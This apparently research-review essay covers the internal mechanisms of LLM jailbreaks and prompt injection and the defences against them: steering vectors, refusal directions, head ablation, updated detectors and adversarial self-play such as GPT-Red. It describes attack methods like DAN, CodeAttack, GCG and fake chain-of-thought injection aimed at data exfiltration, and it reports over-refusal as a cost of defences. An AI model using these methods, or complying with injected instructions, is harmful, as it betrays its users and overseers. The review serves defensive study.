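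Researchers tested 25 types of jailbreak on four chat models and built vectors for the types that worked on each model. They then took 20 successful prompts of each type and subtracted one of these vectors from the model's activations as it read the prompt and answered it. The starting success rate was 100%, since all these prompts had already worked. Subtracting nearly any of the vectors brought the average success rate below 11%, and the least effective vector brought it down to 13.9%. With a random vector of the same length, the rate was still 57–71%.

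Subtracting even the vector for GCG, whose suffixes look meaningless, stopped every jailbreak in the three models where Ball and colleagues tested it. When they added a jailbreak vector instead, 27–93% of harmful requests succeeded, depending on the vector and model, compared with 0–19% for a random vector.

The averages slightly overstate how well the method works because each includes the jailbreak type the vector came from. Each vector also compares a long, elaborate prompt with a short one, so some of what the vectors share may reflect length or extra instructions. A useful control would be to subtract the vectors while the model processes harmless requests in the same templates, and check whether it refuses them.

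### How both results can be right

Ball and colleagues found that the vectors for different jailbreaks mostly had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Suppose that every vector has a shared part c and a part u_j that belongs to one type of jailbreak:

v_j = c + u_j

If the separate parts are equally long and at right angles to c and to each other, the similarity between any two vectors is

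|c|² / (|c|² + |u|²)

A similarity of 0.5 between the vectors for jailbreaks i and j means that their shared part, c, is as long as each separate part, u_i and u_j. Subtracting the vector for jailbreak i from a prompt that uses jailbreak j removes c and leaves u_j − u_i. If the model then refuses, this remainder wasn't enough to jailbreak it.

Real vectors won't divide so neatly, but this shows how the studies' findings can be consistent. A probe may fail on new attacks because it relies on the parts that identify particular attacks, even though all the attacks also share a component that matters. Ball and colleagues' data contained both patterns. Prompts with the same type of jailbreak formed clear clusters, even for GCG, where the suffixes differed from prompt to prompt.

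Jailbreaks might work in a similar way, by lowering the model's estimate of how harmful the request is. Most of the effective jailbreaks reduced the model's activations along the direction that separated harmful questions from harmless ones. But the size of the reduction did not predict success. The "poems" jailbreak, which hides the request among several writing tasks, produced one of the largest reductions but worked only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B. On Qwen 14B, an "evil confidant" persona produced a smaller reduction and worked 97% of the time. Ball and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational.

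### Different routes to compliance

Another way to reconcile the studies is that all successful jailbreaks weaken refusal, but in different ways. *HARC* allows a partial test because it measures harmfulness and refusal separately, harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction and refusal at the formatting tokens that follow. The table shows the results for successful jailbreaks at layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B, with plain harmful requests for comparison. CodeAttack disguises the request as code to complete.

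| Prompt | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Active | Active |
| DAN | Active | Suppressed |
| PAIR | Suppressed | Active |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed |

DAN and CodeAttack seem to succeed in different ways. With DAN, the model detects the harm but its refusal signal is weak, much as in the role-play studies that *SpecCloak* (2026) summarises. With CodeAttack, the model seems to treat the prompt as harmless.

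PAIR doesn't fit the proposed reconciliation, because the model complies even though the refusal direction stays active. So the only result all three attacks share is compliance, which every successful jailbreak produces by definition.

That may be too strict an interpretation of results from one layer. Layer 27 is late in the model, and a direction that controls refusal at an earlier layer may matter less there. *HARC* also calculates its directions from AdvBench requests and ordinary chat prompts, which differ in style. Wang and colleagues showed that a probe can easily learn such differences, so some of PAIR's apparent refusal signal might come from its wording.

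The harmfulness and refusal signals also change once the model starts to answer. In the first 32 tokens of responses to DAN and PAIR, the activations resemble those of other harmful answers, with both signals active, but by then the model is already complying. The signals are weaker during CodeAttack answers, though still distinguishable from those of harmless answers.

*HARC* then trains the model to activate both directions on harmful prompts and neither on harmless ones. Afterwards, DAN and PAIR prompts moved to the region of plain harmful requests, while CodeAttack prompts stayed close to the harmless ones. The next table compares this training with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, using percentages for Llama 3.1 8B. PAP rewrites a request persuasively, and DeepInception places it inside layers of fiction.

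| Training | PAIR | PAP | DeepInception | CodeAttack | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0 | 65.5 | 24.5 | 35.0 | 10.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.7 | 3.7 | 9.0 | 45.5 | 23.9 |
| *HARC* | 6.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 29.0 | 3.5 |

The same training data gave strong resistance to three attacks and little or none to CodeAttack. The harm-recognition account predicts this if the model can recover the request from readable prompts but not from code. Ordinary fine-tuning gave similar protection against PAIR and PAP, so the training data probably accounts for much of the resistance to those two attacks. Over-refusal fell, so it can't explain *HARC*'s gains. The test did not include DAN, so there is no success rate to compare with DAN's move towards the harmful region.

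### Disabling the parts behind one attack

If techniques use different parts of a model, a developer might be able to fix one weakness by changing only the parts responsible. Park, Park and Kang (2025) tried this for the past-tense attack in *ASGUARD*. They identified attention heads that contributed when a past-tense rewrite succeeded but not when it failed, then tested those heads by setting their output to zero.

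After selecting the heads, the full defence, ASGuard, learns how much to scale each of their channels up or down so that the model refuses. It then fine-tunes the whole model on refusals with this scaling in place, and removes the scaling afterwards. This is meant to teach the model a way of refusing that doesn't rely on the vulnerable heads.

The table gives percentages for the past-tense attack and for over-refusal on the hard subset of OR-Bench.

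| Model | Attack, original | Attack, heads zeroed | Attack, ASGuard | Over-refusal, original | Over-refusal, heads zeroed | Over-refusal, ASGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42 | 29 | 8 | 28.9 | 34.7 | 66.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51 | 41 | 8 | 12.9 | 14.6 | 70.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38 | 34 | 19 | 70.5 | 73.6 | 88.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 28 | 22 | 9 | 43.5 | 45.1 | 69.2 |

Zeroing the selected heads reduced the attack's success by 4 to 13 points, compared with 1 or 2 points for random heads. The selected heads therefore contribute to the attack, but most of its success remains without them. They are also imperfect detectors of the past tense, since the best single head distinguished past from present tense 76.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

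ASGuard also helped against attacks it had not targeted. On Llama, Park and colleagues report that the success rate of GCG fell from 15% to 1%, and that of LogiBreak, which rewrites requests in formal logic, fell from 30% to 15%. A version that seems to have been trained on LogiBreak itself did only slightly better, at 13%. These results are weaker evidence that repairing one route protects others than they appear, because the model now often refuses harmless questions.

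In *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare a model's average probability of refusing before and after a defence, separately for harmful and harmless requests. They call a rise in both probabilities a safety shift. If the gap between them widens, the model has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In their tests on LLaVA-1.5, which reads images as well as text, safety training mainly produced a safety shift.

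ASGuard's effect on Llama resembles such a shift. Refusals of toxic prompts rose by 7.9 points, from 88.5% to 96.4%, while refusals of harmless ones rose by 37.9 points. The refusal rate for toxic prompts had less room to rise, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but greater caution could easily explain much of the protection against GCG and LogiBreak. Testing these attacks with the heads merely zeroed would be more informative, since zeroing them raised over-refusal by only 5.8 points.

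One version of ordinary fine-tuning reduced GCG's success rate to 2%, but the model's refusals of toxic prompts fell from 88.5% to 66.1%. Another reduced LogiBreak's success rate to 0%, but refusals of toxic prompts fell to 59.3%. These models seem to have been trained on the relevant attack mixed with ordinary chat. They apparently learned to refuse the attack while becoming more willing to help with harmful requests that didn't use it. The memorisation account explains this well, and a feature for the technique would explain it too, but recognition of harm would not.

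### Jailbreaks that transfer between models

Researchers also say a jailbreak "transfers" when it works on one model and then on another. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open-weight models. To measure how similar two models were, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in each model's activations. The similarity is the number of neighbour pairs found in both models divided by the number found in either.

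A jailbreak that worked strongly on one model was more likely to work on another if the models were similar. No very similar pair had weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues trained three models to imitate another model's answers to harmless instructions. They included some of each imitator's own refusals in the training so that it would keep its safety behaviour. Jailbreaks then transferred better from the imitator to the model it had copied.

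This suggests that some weaknesses depend on how models represent ordinary text. But it doesn't show that two attacks share a mechanism, because role-play attacks could transfer between similar models through one set of features and translation attacks through another. The study therefore can't settle the disagreement between Ball and Kirch.

### A shared end is not a shared technique

Even if every jailbreak weakened the refusal direction, this would not show that models have features for techniques. Role play and a cipher could both weaken it while having nothing else in common. A defence that restores refusal might stop both without detecting either, and training on one could then protect against the other. If the primitives account is right, by contrast, training on role play should help mainly against other role play.

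The findings therefore support different accounts.

- Ball and colleagues' shared component fits the diversity and harm-recognition accounts best, because it gives a reason why training on one attack could help against an unrelated one.
- The poor transfer that Kirch and colleagues report fits both the primitives and memorisation accounts. Leaving out an attack method usually removes its wording and its technique together, so the test can't separate them.
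- The heads that Park and colleagues found are decent evidence for parts of a model that matter more to one technique. A model needs to represent tense to understand language, though, so these heads may have nothing to do with learning from attacks.

The primitives account holds only if the trained model also uses such features when it refuses. Park and colleagues come closest to checking this. They traced the past-tense attack again after ASGuard and found that ten of the eleven original heads no longer appeared on the list. But the heads could still detect tense. The accuracy of one rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, which Park and colleagues interpret as greater specialisation. These accuracies are all multiples of 1/64, so the rise may come from one more prompt being classified correctly. After ASGuard, the model apparently still had its information about tense, but that information affected its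 answers differently.

That could mean that the model had learned to refuse because of the past tense, or that it had stopped treating the past tense as a sign that a request is harmless. Harmless questions about history would help distinguish the two. If the model had learned to refuse because of the past tense, it should also start refusing questions such as how people once baked bread.

None of these studies applied the same probes before and after training on different attack distributions. *HARC* used one training corpus for its comparison, and Park and colleagues used one attack for theirs. Kirch and colleagues fine-tuned their models as a baseline but did not report how the features changed.

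The missing experiment could train copies of a base model on sets like TRIDENT's, with the same requests rewritten through personas for one copy and in the past tense for another. Before training, researchers would find directions for role play, past tense, harmfulness and refusal in the base model, using several wordings of each technique and both harmful and harmless requests. They would then measure these directions again in each trained copy. Because training can rotate a direction without destroying it, they should test the old probe and also train a new one. *HARC* recalculated its directions every 200 training steps for a similar reason.

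They would then remove the role-play direction from the copy trained on personas and attack it again. The accounts make different predictions.

| Account | Effect of removing the role-play direction |
|---|---|
| Memorisation | Little loss of resistance, since the model relies on wording |
| Primitives | Loss of resistance to newly worded role play, but not to other techniques |
| Diversity | No loss specific to role play |
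| Harm recognition | Little loss, whereas removing the harmfulness direction weakens resistance to all attacks |

Removing the role-play direction might also stop the model from playing the role, which would make the attack fail for an unrelated reason. So the researchers would need to remove the direction from both the original model and the copy trained on past-tense requests, and compare how much each one's behaviour changed.

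## Attackers who adapt and defences that are updated

A fixed test set contains attacks written before the test, often against older models. A real attacker reads the refusal and tries something else. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) points out that defences that score well on fixed tests have often failed against attackers who adapt to them, many within hours of release. Keeping the test secret, as MLCommons does, stops developers from training on its prompts, but the attacks still don't change in response to the model.

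Developers can respond by updating a defence whenever new attacks appear, or by training it against an attacker that keeps learning. Both approaches change the distribution of attacks, and therefore what a model could learn from them.

### Updating from a few examples

Peng and colleagues assumed that a developer would see a few successful jailbreaks of each kind and then have to block the rest. For each of six attack methods, they gave the defence as few as one example. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per method, aimed at different harmful requests. The best of their five defences fine-tuned a guard model on these imitations and on harmless queries.

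With one example per method, this lowered the attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks from the same methods and by 93.6% on a set labelled out-of-distribution. The second set contains altered versions of the same six methods, so it does not test new techniques. ReNeLLM, for example, hid requests in LaTeX tables and Python scripts in the training set and in ordinary paragraphs in the test set. The cipher attack switched from Caesar ciphers and ASCII codes to Morse code.

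One of the altered attacks, a version of Crescendo, is close to the BC test in the six-primitive example. Crescendo leads a conversation step by step towards a harmful topic, and the altered version also encodes the user's messages. The training set contained gradual escalation and encoding only separately. The 93.6% is an average over all six methods, so we can infer little from it about this combination.

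A weaker defence in the same study serves as a baseline for memorisation. It blocked any prompt that matched a list of text patterns, which a language model had written from the examples and imitations. This filter responds only to wording, yet with one example per method it cut the success rate of new attacks from the same methods more than 15-fold. A good score on that kind of test is therefore no evidence that a defence has learned a technique. The filter lost much more of its advantage on the altered attacks than the fine-tuned guard model did, which is better evidence that the guard model had learned something beyond the wording.

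The imitations made the guard model much more effective. When Peng and colleagues trained it on the original examples alone, repeated to make a dataset of the same size, about 12% of attacks succeeded across both test sets. With 1,000 imitations per method, about 1.3% did. The methods and the size of the dataset stayed the same, so variety within each method must have helped, although the imitations varied the harmful requests as well as the wording. The guard model is unlikely to have improved just by blocking more of everything, because the team adjusted it to block harmless queries about as often as before. But those queries came from ordinary chatbot use, so the test doesn't show how the guard model treats harmless requests in jailbreak templates.

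### Jailbreaks that change over ten months

Peng and colleagues updated their defence once. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied a detector that kept updating as different jailbreaks gained and lost popularity between February and December 2023. Their dataset has 19,650 harmless prompts from real chatbot users and about 3,900 jailbreaks.

Most of the jailbreaks come from simulated traffic. Piet and colleagues took 76 templates from archived copies of a website where users voted for jailbreaks that worked. For each day, they sampled ten templates, favouring those that were popular or gaining votes, and added a harmful request to each, which produced 3,000 prompts. The other 900 jailbreaks came from online forums and prompt-sharing sites.

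A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Piet and colleagues retrained it every week on all the prompts so far, treating the detector's own labels as correct. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the period, compared with 95.8% for the fixed one. Retraining on human labels did no better. However, self-labelling did not help when it started from only one week of human-labelled data, with a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts. In that case, the self-trained detector caught 97.5%, slightly less than a detector that was never retrained.

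The fixed detector's performance declined less than would be expected if it had only memorised templates. But popular templates stayed in the sample for months, so many of the later jailbreaks used texts from the first month. Testing the detector only on each template's first appearance would show how well it recognises new wording rather than old texts.

Piet and colleagues also tested the weekly detector on a different kind of attack, using GCG and AutoDAN, two automated methods missing from the dataset. It caught only 14% of the GCG prompts that produced harmful answers and 10% of the AutoDAN ones. If such attacks had appeared in its traffic, it would have labelled most of them harmless and then trained on those labels.

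Piet and colleagues also built a monitor to catch new kinds of attack. It ignores the wording of prompts and works on those that have already produced a harmful answer.

1. A language model separates the template from the harmful request.
2. The monitor puts ten other requests, each for a different kind of harm, into the template and sends them to a small chat model.
3. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the monitor labels the template a jailbreak.

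This method caught 79% of the successful GCG attacks and 51% of the successful AutoDAN attacks. It tests what a template does to a model, so it doesn't require knowledge of attack techniques, but it can act only after an attack has worked.

The detector's results fit the primitives account, because new role-play templates reuse a familiar technique and GCG does not. They also fit the memorisation account if the wording of jailbreaks changes slowly. Piet and colleagues assumed attackers did not adapt to the detector. Someone trying to evade it could presumably change the wording much faster.

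### Why an attacker that repeats itself teaches little

If developers wait for attackers to supply examples, the defence always lags behind the attacks. They can instead train one model to attack and another to defend, updating them in turn. With reinforcement learning, the defender gets a reward when it answers safely, and the attacker gets one when the defender gives a harmful answer. As the defender learns to resist a template, the attacker gets less reward for using it, so training shifts the attacker towards the defender's remaining weaknesses, unlike a fixed corpus, which can't adapt.

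The learning rule shows why variety matters. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each task. Training then reinforces or discourages attempt i according to

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

where r_i is the attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If half the attempts earn 1 and half earn 0, the successful ones get +1 and the others −1. If all of them earn 1, there is no difference to learn from and the update is zero. A defender that always resists one template therefore learns nothing from seeing it again, however many other weaknesses it has.

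An attacker trained against a fixed defender can keep repeating attacks that work, because the defender never learns to block them. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, found that such an attacker settled on a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, whatever request it started from. In their method, Self-RedTeam, a single model plays both roles and keeps learning in each. Its attacks were 17.8% more diverse in meaning than those of the attacker trained against a fixed defender.

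Self-RedTeam also includes a version of the wrapped benign prompt. The attacker sometimes tries to make a harmless request look suspicious, and it wins if the defender refuses. A defender that reacts only to the wrapper will lose these rounds, so the training favours recognising harm.

Liu and colleagues give a theoretical argument for self-play. They assume that a refusal scores zero, an unsafe answer scores below zero, and training reaches an equilibrium, where neither the attacker nor the defender can do better by changing strategy alone. If any prompt still got an unsafe answer, the attacker could use it to push the score below zero. The defender would then do better by refusing, so this would not be an equilibrium. At equilibrium, the defender must therefore answer every prompt safely, at least as judged by the model that scores the answers. But real training may never reach an equilibrium,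 and an attacker stuck on a few themes will not find the prompts that the argument relies on.

Attacks can lose variety even when the defender is also being trained. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) alternately trained attackers and defenders with GRPO, but the attackers still settled on a narrow set of framings. The table gives attack success rates for Qwen 2.5 7B before and after training. The figures for Self-RedTeam and for AdvGame, another method that trains both sides, come from AdvGame's developers.

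| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 22.0% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% |
| GRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% |
| GRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% |

Training against the larger GRPO attacker cut the success rate by 75% or more on three of the tests but by only 39% on DAN. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the smaller drop on DAN may be due to the attacker's narrow range of attacks. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training a defender against a more varied attacker. They tried two methods of keeping the attacker's choice of words unpredictable. One increased diversity slightly, and the other left the dominant strategy in place, so making the wording less predictable does not necessarily make the attacker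 use more strategies.

The attacker's strength also mattered. When Bullwinkel and colleagues started with an untrained attacker, the defender soon dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. With this setup, the average attack success rate on DAN was 29.4%, compared with 22.9% for the full method, though results varied by about six points between runs.

### TriPlay-RL and the missing defender scores

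*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) alternates between training an attacker, a defender and a judge. The attacker rewrites 200 harmful requests using nine techniques. It earns rewards for succeeding against several models and for preserving the request's meaning, and loses reward when a prompt resembles its earlier successes in wording or meaning.

The team measured diversity as 1 minus the average similarity among 1,000 prompts, so a score near 0 means the prompts were almost identical. They compared the full method with versions that lacked the penalty, the repeated rounds against a learning defender, or both. The last two columns show how often each attacker succeeded against two fixed models.

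| Attacker's training | Diversity | Success on Llama 3.1 Nemotron Nano 8B | Success on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| No diversity penalty | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| No repeated rounds | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Neither | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

Repeated rounds increased diversity much more than the penalty did. The least diverse attacker had the highest success rate against the weaker model, because one good template was enough, but it succeeded against the stronger model only 0.2% of the time. (The text of *TriPlay-RL* gives 2.8%, which doesn't change the pattern.) Judging attackers only by their success against an easy target would therefore favour those that are least useful for training a defender.

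The comparison does not show that diversity made the defender more robust. Tan and colleagues report the defender's robustness only for the full method, which lowered the attack success rate on JailbreakBench from 31.5% to 4.6% for a 14B model. They don't report it for the version without the penalty, and the two versions without repeated rounds trained only an attacker. Fine-tuning a fresh model on each attacker's prompts, as Kwon and colleagues did with Stable-GFlowNet, would test whether diversity improves robustness.

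### GPT-Red

OpenAI has trained an attacker on a far larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that started from GPT-5.5 and was trained in rounds of self-play, using about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's main models. It trained mostly on prompt injection and less on jailbreaks.

1. The system picks a task, such as searching the web, and one of several defender models.
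2. It chooses something the attacker may edit, such as one search result, and a goal, such as sending private data to an outside address.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, revises it and submits a final version. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules.
4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place. It earns a reward for resisting and completing the task, and the attacker earns one for reaching its goal.
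5. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. Using many defenders with different weaknesses made it tailor its attacks to each one. In one test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others. Using only one defender may help explain why Bullwinkel and colleagues saw a collapse even though that defender was learning.

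OpenAI then used attacks from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. The team held back several kinds of test material.

| Held out from GPT-5.6's training | Result |
|---|---|
| The stronger half of a set of GPT-Red attacks | Resistance rose above 50% |
| One dataset from each broad type of task, and all agentic coding tasks | Resistance rose above 50% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in scenarios from a public competition | Under 4% succeeded |
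| Attacks that people wrote for that competition | None succeeded, after correcting one grading error |

The best result in the first two rows was 89%, but those tests used stronger attacks and new settings without holding out any technique. GPT-Red wrote both halves of the split set, so the stronger half may use the same techniques in more effective wording. In the third row, GPT-Red could revise its attacks after seeing GPT-5.6's behaviour, which makes the test harder than replaying old prompts. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks and may have learned patterns specific to them. An equally strong attacker from another developer would be a better test.

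The largest improvement was on a technique called fake chain-of-thought, in which the inserted text imitates the defender's reasoning so that the defender continues from it. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. The improvement can't be credited to self-play alone, because GPT-5.6 is a later model with different training throughout, and OpenAI had been training its models on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2.

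A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of the attacker. Wallace and colleagues trained a small GPT-5-series model against fixed models, fixed models that could test and revise their attacks, and an attacker that learned through self-play. Training against the learning attacker improved the model fastest and made it the most robust to attacks held out of training. This is decent evidence that training against a learning attacker works better than training against a fixed one.

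This result doesn't show which property of the learning attacker made the difference. Its attacks may have been more varied, stronger or better matched to the defender's current weaknesses, and training it also took extra computing power. Several of the test sets came from other attackers trained by OpenAI, which could favour a defender that had trained against a similar one. Researchers could separate some of these explanations by saving all the attacks from a self-play run and training a new defender on them in random order, for the same number of steps. If the new defender were as robust as the original, the variety and strength of the attacks would be enough to explain the result. If it were less robust, the timing of the attacks would matter too.

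The results are also weaker evidence about jailbreaks than their size suggests. A model can resist prompt injection by detecting that an instruction comes from an untrusted source, but this doesn't help against a jailbreak from the user. Wallace and colleagues also trained on jailbreaks, but their results for GPT-5.6 concern prompt injection.

### What losing to a search shows

A defence that does well on a fixed test but loses to an adaptive attacker has not necessarily memorised the test. Suppose that one model has learned to recognise role play and resists 99% of newly worded role-play attacks, while another has memorised templates and resists 20%. An attacker who makes 500 independent attempts is about 99% likely to beat the first model at least once, and almost certain to beat the second.

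The number of attempts an attacker needs is more informative. On average, it would take 100 attempts to beat the first model and 1.25 to beat the second. Real searches can be faster because the attacker learns from each refusal. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker that revised its attacks in sequence succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts.

The prompt that succeeds also helps show what the defence learned. If it is a training template with a few words changed, memorisation explains the failure well. If the attacker had to switch from role play to a cipher, the defence may have thoroughly learned to resist role play but never learned to resist ciphers.

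Surviving a strong search for jailbreaks is better evidence about whether a model memorised templates than failing to survive one. Rewording a known attack is among the easiest things for an adaptive attacker to try, so a model that depended on wording should fail quickly. If the model survives without refusing harmless requests placed in the same jailbreak wrappers, it has almost certainly learned more than templates, though it could be recognising either the technique or the harm.

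Researchers could use an adaptive attacker to help separate those two possibilities. They would train one copy of a base model to resist persona attacks and another to resist past-tense attacks, then limit the attacker to one technique at a time and count the attempts it needs to break each copy. The primitives account predicts that the attacker will need more attempts against the copy trained on the technique it is using. The harm-recognition account predicts little difference between the copies if both can read the request.
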